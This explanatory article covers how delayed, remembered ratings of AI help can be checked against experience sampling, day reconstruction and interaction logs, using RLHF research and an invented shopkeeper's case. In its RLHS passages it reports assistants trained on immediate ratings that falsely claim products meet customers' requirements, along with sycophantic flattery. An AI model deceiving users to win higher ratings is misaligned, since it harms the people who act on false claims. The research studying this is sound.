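# Checking Remembered Ratings of AI Help Against Records Made at the Time

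## How a delayed rating of AI help is made, and where memory enters

A rating of AI help is a judgement of how well an AI assistant helped the person who used it. It may be a thumb up or down, a score from one to five, a choice between two answers or a reply to a survey. Companies collect ratings to find out whether customers are satisfied, and researchers collect them to compare assistants. Developers also train assistants on ratings, so errors in them can affect the answers other people get.

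Most ratings come at the end of a conversation, before anyone can know whether the help worked. A *delayed rating* comes after the consequences have begun to show. Someone who has lived with a recommendation for three months no longer has to guess how it will turn out. But they may have forgotten most of the conversation, and people tend to fill the gaps with what they have learned since. A *remembered rating* is a delayed rating that someone gives from memory, without looking at any record.

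Four kinds of record made at the time can be used to check a delayed rating. *Experience sampling* prompts people many times during daily life for short answers about what they feel, do or think. In *day reconstruction*, people divide the previous day into episodes and rate each one. An *interaction log* is the verbatim, time-stamped text of what the user and the assistant wrote, with any actions the assistant took. A *registered prediction* is a claim with a probability, a date and a test of whether it came true, stored before the outcome is known in a form that can't be changed.

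### How ratings train an assistant

A chat assistant starts as a language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict how a passage continues. Developers tune the model on sample answers so that it replies to requests instead of merely continuing them. Then comes *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). Raters look at two answers to the same request and pick the better one, and developers use thousands of these picks to fit a second model, the *reward model*, which gives every answer a number. They adjust the reward model until the following formula matches the picks as closely as possible:

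P(rater prefers A to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here r(A) is the number for answer A, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any difference into a probability. Equal numbers give 50%, and a lead of 2 for answer A gives about 88%. A learning algorithm then changes the assistant so that its answers get higher numbers, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular shortcut, adjusts the assistant directly from the picks, without a reward model.

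*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical overview of the method, treats human feedback as a partial and noisy observation of the usefulness people care about, which is hidden. Noise is the smaller worry because it averages out over many raters. If most raters share a bias, however, the reward model learns it as though it were part of usefulness, and training then pushes the assistant towards it.

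### The forecast inside a rating given on the spot

One such lean arises whenever people ask for help with a decision. At the end of the conversation nothing has happened yet, so the rating can only be as good as the rater's forecast, and much of the forecast comes from the assistant. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, turned this observation into a pair of definitions and a set of experiments. (The title stands for reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation.)

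They locate the value of advice in what happens after the user acts on it. A user's utility is a discounted sum of rewards:

U = Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ; θ)

In this sum s is the state of the world at time t, a is what the user does, θ stands for the user's preferences, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Write EU(s, z) for the average of U when events start from world state s and the user is in state of mind z. The two definitions then differ in one place only:

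foresight value = average of EU(s, z), with s drawn from b(s | z)

hindsight value = average of EU(s, z), with s drawn from P(s | w)

The b in the foresight value is the user's belief about the world, and it depends on z, which the conversation has shaped. An assistant that overpraises a product therefore raises the foresight value without making anyone better off. The P in the hindsight value comes from a *world model*, a simulator of what happens next. Developers can keep its internal state w independent of the conversation by leaving the conversation out of its input. The assistant's words then affect the hindsight value only through what the user goes on to do.

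Liang and colleagues tested the idea by simulating an online shop, a restaurant guide and a course adviser. In the shop, each scenario offers three products whose features the assistant can see and the customer cannot, and the customer has one absolute requirement. A large language model played the customer and gave the ratings, producing 11,000 comparisons for each setting. *True utility* is 0 if the customer buys nothing and −1 if the product fails the requirement. Otherwise it is the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid.

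One scenario shows the mechanism well. A customer needs a television with 8K resolution. Option A has it and costs $1,860, option C has it and costs $1,438, and option B costs $1,010 with no resolution listed. An assistant trained on immediate ratings told the customer that B was the cheapest 8K set, and the customer chose B, expecting a perfect purchase. An assistant trained with hindsight recommended C, which scores 1. (Buying A would have scored 0.77.)

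Across the test scenarios, Llama-2-7B trained on immediate ratings reached an average satisfaction of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while true utility fell to −0.71. When the simulated raters learned whether the purchase met the requirement before rating, satisfaction was 0.41 and true utility was 0.18. The simulator did not have to be very good, since true utility was still 0.12 when the small assistant model itself served as the simulator. Liang and colleagues had predicted this because a simulator's mistakes do not depend on what the assistant wrote, so the assistant has nothing to gain from them by distorting the conversation.

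*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by largely the same group, measured how often the assistant in the same shop claimed that a product had the wanted feature. Before training on immediate ratings, Llama-3-8B made this claim in 20.9% of cases where the product data didn't show whether the feature was present and in 11.8% of cases where the data ruled it out. After training, the figures were 84.5% and 67.9%.

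These are small models, and their final training rewarded only on-the-spot satisfaction, so the size of the effect may not carry over to commercial assistants. Ratings also don't explain every pleasing answer. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) traced sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and mirror their views, through every checkpoint of fully open training pipelines and found that it came mainly from the first training on raw text and the tuning on sample answers. Sycophancy is a different fault from inventing product features, so both results can hold, but better ratings would then fix only part of the problem.

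### Raters who learned the outcome

Liang and colleagues also ran their shop experiment with 200 people recruited online. In each of 10 scenarios, 10 people used a version of Llama-3-8B trained on immediate ratings, and another 10 used a version trained with hindsight. Participants saw the items, received a requirement, and asked the chatbot about the feature or the price. They decided whether to buy, then rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the item met the requirement, while non-buyers received no new information. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep the item or return it.

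| Assistant trained on | Rating before the outcome | Rating after the outcome | True utility | Regret rate (item returned) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 0.64 |
| Ratings with hindsight | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 0.23 |

Participants rated the two assistants almost the same before the outcome, but a full point apart afterwards. Immediate ratings of the hindsight-trained assistant correlated with true utility. Liang and colleagues found no significant correlation for the other assistant, so its immediate ratings gave little or no information about whether it had served people well.

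That is good evidence for waiting until the outcome is in, but it doesn't show what waiting does to memory. The median participant finished the study in 4 minutes and 54 seconds, so the conversation was still fresh at the second rating, and the outcome was stated on the screen. The accompanying theory doesn't account for forgetting either. Liang and colleagues prove that if raters see N steps of consequences, the error from everything they have not yet seen is at most γ^(N+1) × (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ), where r_max and r_min are the largest and smallest possible rewards. With γ at 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, the bound is 9 for no hindsight, about 2.5 for 12 steps and about 0.04 for 52. On this account a longer wait is always better, but the proof assumes that the rater can still see all N steps when rating.

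Even when memory is perfect, a delayed rating can miss a problem with the help, because the outcome informs people only about the option they took. In a failure case that Liang and colleagues report, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. The hindsight-trained assistant recommended a suitable one at $950 and didn't mention another at $770. The customer bought the $950 machine, which met the requirement, so a rater who learned only that had no reason to complain.

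### From conversation to score

Outside a five-minute experiment, more happens before someone gives a delayed rating, as in this invented example. Mara, a shopkeeper, asks an AI assistant how to spend less time on her accounts. The assistant recommends a bookkeeping program and tells her it has an 80% chance of saving her at least five hours a week by week 12. Privately, Mara thinks the chance is 40%, but she adopts the program anyway. By week 12 it saves her two hours a week, and someone asks her to rate the assistant's help.

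Mara arrives at her rating in five steps. In the *conversation*, the assistant gives her information, including the 80% figure. She then makes the *decision*, drawing on the assistant's forecast and her own doubts. The *outcome* builds up over twelve weeks of using the program and is measured at two hours. To judge the help, she relies on her *recollection* of a conversation from three months ago, the weeks in between, and what she had hoped for at the start. Last, she turns all of this into a *score*.

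Suppose the advice is worth 1 if the program saves five hours a week and 0 if it does not. If Mara had rated the help on the first day, she would have given it 0.4 based on her own belief, or 0.8 if the assistant had persuaded her to accept its figure. The program and its future results would have been the same in both cases. RLHS removes this distortion. It is also gone from Mara's case by week 12, because she no longer needs a forecast.

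Mara has to rely on her recollection instead. Whether the assistant advised her well depends on exactly what it claimed. Saving two hours falls short of a promised five but is still a saving, and an honest 80% forecast is wrong one time in five. Mara may give the assistant one star if she remembers it promising five hours, or four if she remembers it suggesting that the program might save some time, and either score could go into training.

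Researchers already collect ratings after a delay like this. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 people in the UK talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed their health, careers or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, the researchers asked, "Did the advice you followed make you feel better?" People who reported following the advice rated its value about one point higher on a five-point scale than people who did not. The gap was just as large in the control group, so advice on a personal problem was rated no more helpful than a chat about hobbies. Whether people had followed the advice was also self-reported, and Luettgau and colleagues warn that social desirability or inaccurate recall may have affected those reports.

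People may also rate the same help differently right after receiving it and later. In *AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability* (2026), participants answered a standard question about how likely they were to recommend a goal-setting chatbot, once immediately and again two weeks later. The chatbot's lead over the control condition shrank from 0.86 standard deviations to 0.32. Two weeks of experience may have given people a sounder view of a pleasant conversation, or their memory of it may have faded. The two scores cannot separate these explanations, and only the first is a reason to trust the later score more.

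### What memory can rebuild

Mara's recollection has three parts that may have changed since the first day: what was said, how the weeks felt, and what she expected.

Mara has probably forgotten most of what was said. Psychologists measure this kind of forgetting by recording a conversation, dividing the transcript into small units of meaning and counting how many of them people include when they later write down all they can remember. *Remembering conversation in group settings* (Brown-Schmidt, Jaeger and colleagues, 2024) cites an earlier experiment in which people recalled 16.7% of their own contributions after one week and 12.7% of their partner's. Not every experiment finds this advantage for one's own words, and the people in these studies were talking to each other, not typing to a machine. Still, the sentence that matters most to Mara's rating came from the assistant, and she has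 had twelve weeks to forget it. She may also be unsure who proposed what. *The AI Memory Gap* (Zindulka, Goller and colleagues, 2025) found that after a week people often misattributed ideas and sentences they had produced with a chatbot. An interaction log can be used to check both what was said and who said it, because it preserves the 80% and the words around it, but it doesn't record how Mara understood them.

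*How it felt* is harder to recover because it was never written down. Medicine has long had the same difficulty with patients who must judge how far they have improved. *Responsiveness of PROMIS and Patient Health Questionnaire (PHQ) Depression Scales*, an analysis of three clinical trials, avoids it by comparing a mood rating taken at the start with another taken at follow-up. A patient who was "severely unhappy or down" (3) and is now "mildly" so (1) has improved by 2, without having to remember the earlier mood. A direct question about change is open to recall and reconstruction bias, and a few studies suggest that the answer depends more on the patient's present state. Mara's present state in week 12 might be irritation at a program that crashed yesterday, or relief that the quarter's accounts are done. Checking her account of the weeks would require *momentary reports*, which are her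 answers about what she felt or did at the moment she was asked. Experience sampling collects these reports, and day reconstruction approximates them a day later. Researchers call the difference between a remembered rating of a period and the average of its momentary reports the *memory-experience gap*.

People rate AI help against *what was expected* of it. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) gave each of 162 people one of six language models, after showing them a page that described the model accurately, oversold it or undersold it. Participants rated the model before and after doing three tasks with it, using two questionnaires, one about usefulness and ease of use and the other about intelligence. The change in their ratings was associated with whether the model had met their expectations (standardised coefficients of 0.47 and 0.50) and with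 how much confidence they had gained in working with it (0.47 and 0.36). The quality of what they produced did not significantly predict the change (−0.01 and 0.11).

That last result deserves some caution. Another AI model graded the work, and it agreed only modestly with human judges, who also agreed only modestly with one another. Such a noisy measure of quality will correlate weakly with anything. The link to expectations also exists partly because the two questions were similar. Even so, the expectations in that experiment were at most one session old, whereas Mara's are twelve weeks old and she now knows how things turned out.

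People who know an outcome tend to misremember having expected it, which psychologists call *hindsight bias*. Mara may come to remember her 40% as lower, until she is sure she never believed in the program, and then blame the assistant for advice she thinks she saw through at the time. Checking for this in her case takes two registered predictions, the assistant's and her own. The assistant's 80% is in the log, but her 40% never appeared in the conversation, so unless she wrote it down before week 12, her memory is the only source for it.

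## Experience sampling: asking while it happens

Experience sampling would have given Mara a record of how the twelve weeks felt, made up of answers that need little or no memory.

Suzanne Prescott developed the method in the 1970s as a doctoral student of the psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi at the University of Chicago. In 1977 they and a fellow student, Reed Larson, published one of the first studies to use it, on the daily lives of adolescents. In the paper version, participants carry a journal of identical pages and fill in a page whenever a preset stopwatch goes off. A phone app now prompts them instead. Clinical researchers use the same idea under the name *ecological momentary assessment*, where "ecological" means that people answer in their ordinary surroundings rather than in a laboratory.

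### Running a study

Researchers first choose a schedule for the prompts. On a *random* schedule, they divide the waking day into blocks and the app prompts people at an unpredictable moment in each. In *Objective risk and protective factors for momentary and daily loneliness*, participants received eight prompts a day for a week, one in each block of an hour and three quarters between 8 a.m. and 10 p.m. Because the answers sample the whole day, their average can represent it. On a *fixed* schedule, prompts come at set times, such as every four hours. Leertouwer, Cramer and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Review of Explicit and Implicit Assumptions When Providing Personalized Feedback* that this can catch people in the same situations every day, because they have routines. For example, a shopkeeper prompted at noon every day would often report on the lunch rush. On an *event-triggered*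 schedule, people answer after a particular event, such as a meal, so researchers learn about every instance of that event and nothing else.

The choice matters for AI help because people use assistants in short bursts. Someone who spends 20 minutes a day with one would be using it at only one or two of the 56 prompts in the loneliness study. Event-triggered prompts waste far fewer questions, but they can't show whether the help made the rest of the day better.

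Most items are short, such as "I feel irritated" or "I can concentrate well", two of the eleven in *Psychometric Evaluation of Ecological Momentary Assessment Items for Mood*. The period a question covers matters more than its length. "How sad do you feel right now?" needs almost no memory, but it misses whatever happened between prompts. "How sad did you feel since the last prompt?" picks up a bad half-hour, but people have to recall and summarize how they felt. Leertouwer and colleagues call answers of the second kind *ecological retrospective assessment*, and they place the methods on a line from experiencing to remembering. Day reconstruction is somewhere on that line too, but researchers disagree about where.

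Questions about AI can unintentionally rely on memory. In *Memory-Driven Self-Disclosure and Relational Turning Points* (2026), participants filled in a questionnaire after each of ten sessions with a conversational AI. It included the statement "It is fun to talk with this conversational AI." By the tenth session, a participant's answer covered the nine earlier conversations as well as the one that had just ended.

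Researchers also decide how long a prompt stays open. In *Emotional reactivity and decision-making under social deprivation*, participants received 50 surveys over ten days. The four routine surveys each day stayed open for 90 minutes, and the app sent a reminder after an hour. A longer window brings in more answers, but it also lets people wait for a quiet moment, which can make their answers less representative of the whole day.

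Participants' workload depends on the length of the study and the number of questions. *The relationship between mental state decoding and real-world social functioning* used up to ten prompts a day for seven days, each with 30 to 34 questions. Anyone who answered every prompt gave more than 2,000 answers. People skip some prompts when the workload is this heavy, and frequent questions can change the feelings being measured.

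At the end, researchers reduce each person's answers to a few numbers, usually averages. *Willingness to trust is reduced by loneliness and paranoia* averaged a week of answers to "I feel lonely" into one score per person.

### Mara's eight reports

Write x₁, x₂, …, xₙ for a person's momentary reports in the order they came in. Their mean is

M = (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ) / n

If R is the remembered rating of the same period, the memory-experience gap is R − M. The *peak-end rule* is a hypothesis about R. According to this rule, people judge a past experience by averaging its most intense moment and its last one:

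PE = (x_peak + xₙ) / 2

Suppose an app prompted Mara eight times during the twelve weeks, always while she was using the bookkeeping program, and asked how frustrated she felt from 0 to 10. She answered 2, 3, 2, 6, 3, 2, 3 and 7, the last on a day when the program crashed. The mean of her reports is 3.5. Her highest and last reports are both 7, so the peak-end value is 7. If the rule describes her well, she will remember the program as very frustrating, even though six of her eight reports were 3 or lower.

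If the 7 had come first and the other reports had followed in the same order, the mean would still be 3.5, but the peak-end value would drop from 7 to 5. If Mara had given each of her six low reports twice and still ended on the 7, the mean would fall to about 3.1, but the peak-end value would stay at 7. Psychologists call this insensitivity to length *duration neglect*.

Leertouwer and colleagues treat both formulas as cases of one weighted average:

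R = (w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ) / (w₁ + … + wₙ)

In a weighted average of moments, equal weights give the mean. The peak-end rule weights the peak and the end equally and ignores everything else. In one version of the average, the moments are those a person remembers, so memory can differ from experience in two ways. People may retrieve an unrepresentative set of moments, because striking moments and those that match their present mood come back more easily. They may also weight the retrieved moments unevenly.

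A gap between R and M does not prove either bias, because the person and the researcher may have summarised the same weeks differently. If someone asks Mara how frustrating the program was and she answers with what she felt most often, she will say 2 or 3. That is below her mean of 3.5, so a researcher would record a gap even though she remembered accurately. Asking her for an average would remove the mismatch, but people don't normally judge their past that way.

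The momentary reports can also be inaccurate. Intense moments are often brief, and people tend to ignore their phones during them. Leertouwer and colleagues conclude that memory may overemphasise such moments while experience sampling underemphasises them.

### How big the gap is, and which way it points

In *Memorable meals*, Villinger, Wahl and colleagues (2021) studied eating, which is ordinary and repeated, and so closer to months of using an assistant than surgery or a holiday is. They asked 103 people, nearly all students, to log everything they ate for eight days and rate each meal or snack on sliders from 0 to 100. Participants logged 2,733 meals and snacks. They rated their eating over the whole period from memory when the eight days ended, and again four weeks later.

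Ratings averaged 80.44 in the moment and 75.35 when recalled right after the study, a difference of 0.72 standard deviations. Four weeks later, the recalled average was 79.31, which was not significantly different from the average in the moment.

Individual memories had not become more accurate, though. Right after the study, 74 people remembered their meals as worse than they had rated them and 29 remembered them as better. Four weeks later, 51 remembered them as worse and 52 as better. The typical size of a person's error, ignoring its direction, was about 8 points both times, but by the fourth week the errors cancelled out. Such errors do little harm to a reward model, but they would still leave Mara's own rating wrong.

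One theory of these changes is that people rely more on general beliefs, such as "I enjoy food", as they forget the details. Villinger and colleagues asked participants at the start how much they generally enjoyed eating, and the answers predicted the four-week memory no better than the immediate memory (standardised coefficients of 0.23 and 0.29).

Urban, Charles and colleagues (2018), in *Depression history and memory bias for specific daily emotions*, also found that people overestimated their negative emotions when they looked back. For eight days, 1,657 American adults reported how much of the day they had felt each of 27 emotions, on a scale from 0 to 4. On the last day they answered the same questions about the past week. They overestimated anger the most and did not significantly misjudge their positive emotions.

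The 158 people with a recent history of depression overestimated negative emotions more than the others did. The difference was reliable but small, accounting for about 2% of the variance that other factors left unexplained (partial η² = 0.023). The daily reports were made at the end of the day and already relied on some memory, so the study compares a short recall with a longer one.

Other researchers have found the opposite for pleasant feelings. In the studies that Leertouwer and colleagues reviewed, people usually remembered more emotion, both pleasant and unpleasant, than they had reported at the time. But some studies found the effect only for positive feelings, others only for negative ones, and one found no gap. Some people with symptoms of depression or borderline personality disorder remembered less positive feeling than they had reported.

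These results are too mixed for developers to correct remembered ratings of AI help by adding or subtracting a fixed amount. Mara's overall rating of the help is probably more like a rating of meals than a report of mood, which is a weak reason to expect her remembered rating to be too low.

Averages also reveal little about whether remembered ratings rank people correctly from most to least satisfied. *Retrospective Ratings of Emotions* (Mill, Realo and Allik, 2016) tested this with 110 Estonians, half of them students and half aged 61 to 84. Participants received seven random prompts a day for two weeks and responded to 83% of them. They also rated each day that evening and the full two weeks at the end.

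| Emotion | Fortnight's memory and momentary reports | Evening ratings and momentary reports |
|---|---|---|
| Happiness | 0.38 | 0.43 |
| Sadness | 0.34 | 0.50 |
| Fear | 0.22 | 0.30 |
| Anger | 0.18 | 0.40 |

These are correlations, and even the highest in the first column means that momentary happiness accounted for only about 14% of the differences in what people remembered. Forgetting is not the only reason the correlations are low. The questionnaire about the fortnight differed from the one people answered in the moment, and most people reported hardly any fear or anger in the moment, so those ratings varied little.

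Mill and colleagues also found that tired people remembered their day as worse than it had been. For each extra point of evening tiredness on a four-point scale, remembered sadness was 0.14 points higher and remembered happiness 0.14 points lower than the day's momentary reports would predict. Mara may therefore give a lower rating if she is asked late in the evening than if she is asked at breakfast.

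### Does the peak-end rule hold?

The first evidence for the rule came from unpleasant experiences in the laboratory. *When More Pain is Preferred to Less* (1993) describes an experiment in which people watched short films without plots, ranging from penguins at play to an amputation, and rated their feelings continuously. Each film had two versions, one three times as long as the other. A weighted average of the peak and final ratings predicted people's overall ratings well, but the film's length did not independently predict them.

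In another experiment from the same year, people held a hand in water at 14°C for 60 seconds. In a second trial they did the same and then kept the hand in for 30 more seconds at 15°C. They rated the longer trial as less painful, although they knew it had lasted longer.

A later meta-analysis, *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?* (Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues, 2022), found a large peak-end effect that held across the conditions examined. This effect was stronger than the effects of an experience's duration, beginning or lowest point.

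So peaks and endings predict what people say afterwards. People may still be drawing on the rest of the experience, because one with a high peak and a high ending usually has a high average too. Schäfer, Zimmermann and Sedlmeier (2014), in *How we remember the emotional intensity of past musical experiences*, tried to separate the effects of peaks and endings from the effect of the average. They asked 54 psychology students to move a slider to show how intense their emotions were while listening to 11 songs. Later the students heard a 20-second snippet of each song and rated the whole song.

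The average of the slider readings correlated with the later rating at 0.81 and the peak-end value at 0.78, so either alone would have seemed to explain the rating well. The two measures also correlated with each other at 0.90. When Schäfer and colleagues put both into one statistical model, the average had more than twice the influence of the peak-end value (standardised coefficients of 0.59 and 0.26). They also note that nearly all the support for the peak-end rule comes from negative experiences.

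The rule does even worse when an experience consists of many separate episodes. In the meals study, the worst meal predicted what people remembered (a coefficient of 0.41), but the best and last meals did not. Taking a hand out of cold water is a clear ending, but nothing marks the last meal of an eight-day study as one. Mill and colleagues cite earlier work in which people judged a whole day's emotions by something closer to the average. Mara's twelve weeks resemble the meals more than the cold water, so her remembered frustration will more likely fall between 3.5 and 7 than at 7, with the crash raising it.

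### Sampling people's experience of AI

Researchers have begun to apply the method to chatbots, mostly with event-triggered prompts. In *Beyond Her*, Deng, Xie and colleagues (2026) studied role-play companions, chatbots that play a fictional character and that people use for company or emotional support. For seven days, 102 people chatted on a platform the researchers had modelled on Character.ai. An emoji mood scale appeared three times a day, at the first login, after five minutes of chat and after five minutes more. Participants also filled in the PHQ-8, a standard depression questionnaire, before the chats began, on day 7 and on day 14. Deng and colleagues call the study a 14-day ecological momentary assessment, but the momentary reports stopped on day 7.

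Deng and colleagues sorted people into four groups by depression, loneliness and anxiety. Within a day, mood tended to rise from the first report to the third, and the rise was significant in three of the groups. But in the same reports, mood in the mainly anxious group fell between day 1 and day 6. Someone in that group could truthfully remember the chats as comforting and the week as bad.

The anxious group had 12 members, and everyone in the study used the chatbot, so the fall may have had nothing to do with it. Deng and colleagues also report that depression scores in a group of ten people with mild distress improved during the week of chats and then worsened once the chats stopped. The published figures for the worsening are inconsistent, because a Z statistic of 1.05 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.29, not the reported 0.040.

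The PHQ-8 is itself a remembered rating. Its standard form asks about the past two weeks, so on day 7 it also covers the week before the chats began. The mood scale appeared only during use, so it could not record how people felt an hour after logging off. In interviews that Deng and colleagues held beforehand, some users said that was when the bad feelings came back.

Two other projects found the same short-term improvement. In *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (2025), 334 people who had talked to a chatbot reported more momentary happiness than 193 who had written journal entries on the same topics. The difference was greatest for topics such as depression and guilt. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* includes a week-long study in which people consistently felt less lonely right after using a companion. It also found that people underestimate how much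 these companions help, so a user's general opinion of an assistant can be too low as well as too high.

Fewer studies repeatedly collect ratings of the assistant than repeatedly collect mood. In *MemUse* (2026), 40 people chatted with an AI diary companion over four months and rated each of 1,872 sessions from 1 to 7. Immediate ratings avoid the problem of forgetting, but people can still give them out of habit, and nine of the 40 gave almost the same score every time. The researchers excluded those nine, along with two people whose entries looked pasted or templated, and kept 1,270 sessions.

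A score for a whole session also doesn't show which parts of the session led to it. *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (2026) uses the original users' ratings of single answers, on the grounds that a few turns decide whether someone is satisfied and a score for the whole conversation dilutes them. In Mara's conversation, the turn to ask about would be the one containing the 80% figure.

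Diary studies collect longer but less frequent reports than experience sampling. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (Vecchione, Ye and colleagues, 2026) followed 18 Americans who were already using general chatbots for emotional support. Eight of them kept a diary for four weeks, noting which chatbot they used, why they used it and what happened in the exchange, with the option of attaching the transcript. One participant said of how the habit began, "I actually don't remember how I got started." A diary could have recorded this only if the participant had started it before using chatbots for support.

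A diary's format can also lead people to report things they would not have raised themselves. In *Learning by Chatting?* (2026), people learning a topic with either ChatGPT or Google received a sample paragraph to complete, and one of its sentences began "one aspect I found unsatisfying or challenging was". Participants could write their own version, but anyone who followed the template had to come up with a complaint, even after a session that went well.

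AI can also ask the questions. A rating such as Mara's 6 shows that something was frustrating but not what, so researchers usually interview the person to find out. The psychologist Russell Hurlburt originated *descriptive experience sampling*, in which a beeper goes off at random and a trained interviewer later helps the person describe that exact moment. Trained interviewers are scarce, so these studies rarely have more than ten participants.

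Carmon, Bersch and colleagues (2026), in *Capturing Inner Experience At Scale*, worked with Hurlburt on an app called Introscope, in which a language model conducts the interview. They first told a model to imitate transcripts of expert interviews. The model drifted from the moment of the beep, accepted vague answers and tried to please the participant.

The current version follows fixed steps. It grades each reply on eleven scales, such as whether the person has pinned down the exact moment, and updates a list of what is established, uncertain or ruled out. It then asks one question that does not suggest an answer. Carmon and colleagues have not yet compared it with expert interviewers. Eagerness to please would be a particular problem if the interviewer asked people about another chatbot.

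No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have compared people's momentary ratings of an assistant with their later ratings of it from memory. Zindulka and colleagues tested people's memory of who had produced which idea, not of how much the chatbot had helped. *MemUse* collected momentary ratings but did not ask participants at the end how satisfied they had been over the whole four months. Asking would have allowed a comparison for every participant, though the answers would not have rested on memory alone, because participants could read summaries of their earlier conversations before each session.

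## Day reconstruction: rebuilding yesterday in episodes

Mara's eight momentary reports miss almost all of the twelve weeks. Day reconstruction covers a whole day at a time. People answer all the questions in one sitting, usually the next day, so the questions don't interrupt their work, but they have to remember how they felt.

Kahneman, Krueger and colleagues (2004) proposed day reconstruction in *A Survey Method for Characterizing Daily Life Experience* as a substitute for experience sampling, which they considered expensive, burdensome and poor at catching brief or uncommon events. They still called experience sampling the gold standard and intended day reconstruction to reproduce its results.

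### The procedure

Respondents first answer a few general questions about themselves and their satisfaction with life. They then write a diary of the previous day, thinking of it as "a continuous series of scenes or episodes in a film". They give each episode a short name, such as "commuting to work", and note roughly when it began and ended. A new place, activity or companion usually marks the start of a new episode, and most episodes last between 15 minutes and two hours.

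Respondents never hand in their diaries, so they can write whatever helps them remember. They finish the diary before they rate anything. According to *As cold as a fish?*, a later study that used the method, this order keeps people from concentrating on the most memorable events.

Respondents go back through the episodes only after this step, answering the same questions about each one: when it started and ended, which of 16 activities they were doing, where they were, who they were with and how they felt. They rate 12 feelings, including "happy", "impatient" and "tired", from 0 (not at all) to 6 (very much).

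Because every episode has a length, researchers can average a feeling over time and not just over episodes. If fᵢ is the rating of episode i and dᵢ is its length in minutes, the duration-weighted average is

F = (d₁f₁ + … + dₙfₙ) / (d₁ + … + dₙ)

This is the weighted average from the previous section with minutes as the weights. A long, dull afternoon therefore counts for more than a short argument, however well the person remembers the argument.

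### Episodes against general beliefs

People asked how much they enjoy an activity in general tend to think of a model example, which may not be typical, and to avoid answers that would sound bad. Kahneman and colleagues illustrate this with childcare, contrasting "I enjoy my kids" with "but they were a pain last night". In earlier surveys that asked for general ratings, time with one's children ranked as the most enjoyable activity. When their own respondents rated specific episodes from the day before, taking care of children ranked twelfth out of 16 activities for positive feeling, not far above working and commuting.

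People can answer a general question about an AI assistant from their opinions about AI, and about whether they use it well, without recalling a single conversation. It is harder to answer from opinion when the question is how they felt between two and half past two yesterday.

The first survey contained evidence that people do recall their episodes. Respondents' tiredness ratings followed a V, falling from the morning and rising again later, and earlier experience sampling data had the same shape. Most people would expect to get steadily more tired as the day goes on, so respondents probably did not produce this pattern from their beliefs about tiredness.

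### How closely it matches momentary reports

Kahneman and colleagues based that comparison on 909 employed women who had worked the day before. The women took 45 to 75 minutes to complete the questionnaire and reported an average of 14.1 episodes, each lasting about an hour. The experience sampling data came from a different group, so the match was between the shapes of an average day and could not show whether any one woman had remembered her own day correctly.

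Dockray, Grant and colleagues (2010), in *A Comparison of Affect Ratings Obtained with Ecological Momentary Assessment*, used both methods with the same 94 working women. The women rated their happiness, tiredness, stress and anger or frustration six times during a working day and six times during a leisure day. They reconstructed each day when it ended, and the researchers compared the two sets of ratings for the same hours. Between-person correlations ranged from 0.58 for stress on the working day to 0.90 for happiness on the leisure day.

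Dockray and colleagues had corrected these correlations for measurement error, which makes them higher than the raw ones. The usual correction is

corrected r = observed r / √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

Reliability is a measure's consistency on a scale from 0 to 1. If both measures had a reliability of 0.8, an observed correlation of 0.6 would rise to 0.75 after correction. The corrected figure estimates how well the two methods would agree without random error, but the ratings people use still contain that error. The women also reconstructed each day that same evening, so they had less time to forget than people who do it the next day.

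Schneider, Junghaenel and colleagues (2020), in *Comparability of Emotion Dynamics Derived From Ecological Momentary Assessments, Daily Diaries*, compared three methods. For a week, 90 Americans aged 51 to 87 reported how happy and sad they felt at that moment six times a day. Every evening they also moved a slider to show how happy and sad they had felt that day, and once during the week they reconstructed the previous day. The researchers calculated several measures for each person and correlated them across methods.

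| Measure for each person | Evening slider and momentary reports | Day reconstruction and momentary reports |
|---|---|---|
| Average happiness | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Average sadness | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| How much happiness varied | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| How much sadness varied | 0.80 | 0.47 |
| Size of changes in happiness between reports | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| Size of changes in sadness between reports | 0.70 | 0.37 |

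Day reconstruction was good at identifying who was happier on the whole and much worse at capturing how people's feelings moved. It also lost to a simple slider that takes a few seconds. The comparison favoured the slider, since people used it on all seven days and reconstructed only one. But when Schneider and colleagues compared the reconstruction with momentary reports from that same day only, the correlations hardly changed. (Those same-day averages rested on as few as three reports, which would have made them less reliable.)

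Sadness also varied less across people's reconstructed episodes than across their momentary reports, with average standard deviations of 5.8 and 9.1 on a 100-point scale. Happiness varied about equally in both. People may therefore forget some of their bad moments overnight, which matters when checking whether an assistant caused any.

In *A Direct Comparison of the Day Reconstruction Method and the Experience Sampling Method*, Lucas and colleagues report two studies that compared the methods moment by moment. The methods agreed well on how much time people as a group spent in different situations and how they felt in them on average, but poorly on how one person's feelings differed from moment to moment. The researchers concluded that for many common purposes the two methods do not provide the same information.

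A day reconstruction could help check whether people who rate an assistant highly had better days than those who rate it poorly. It is weaker evidence about which hour of Mara's day went wrong.

### Where beliefs come back in

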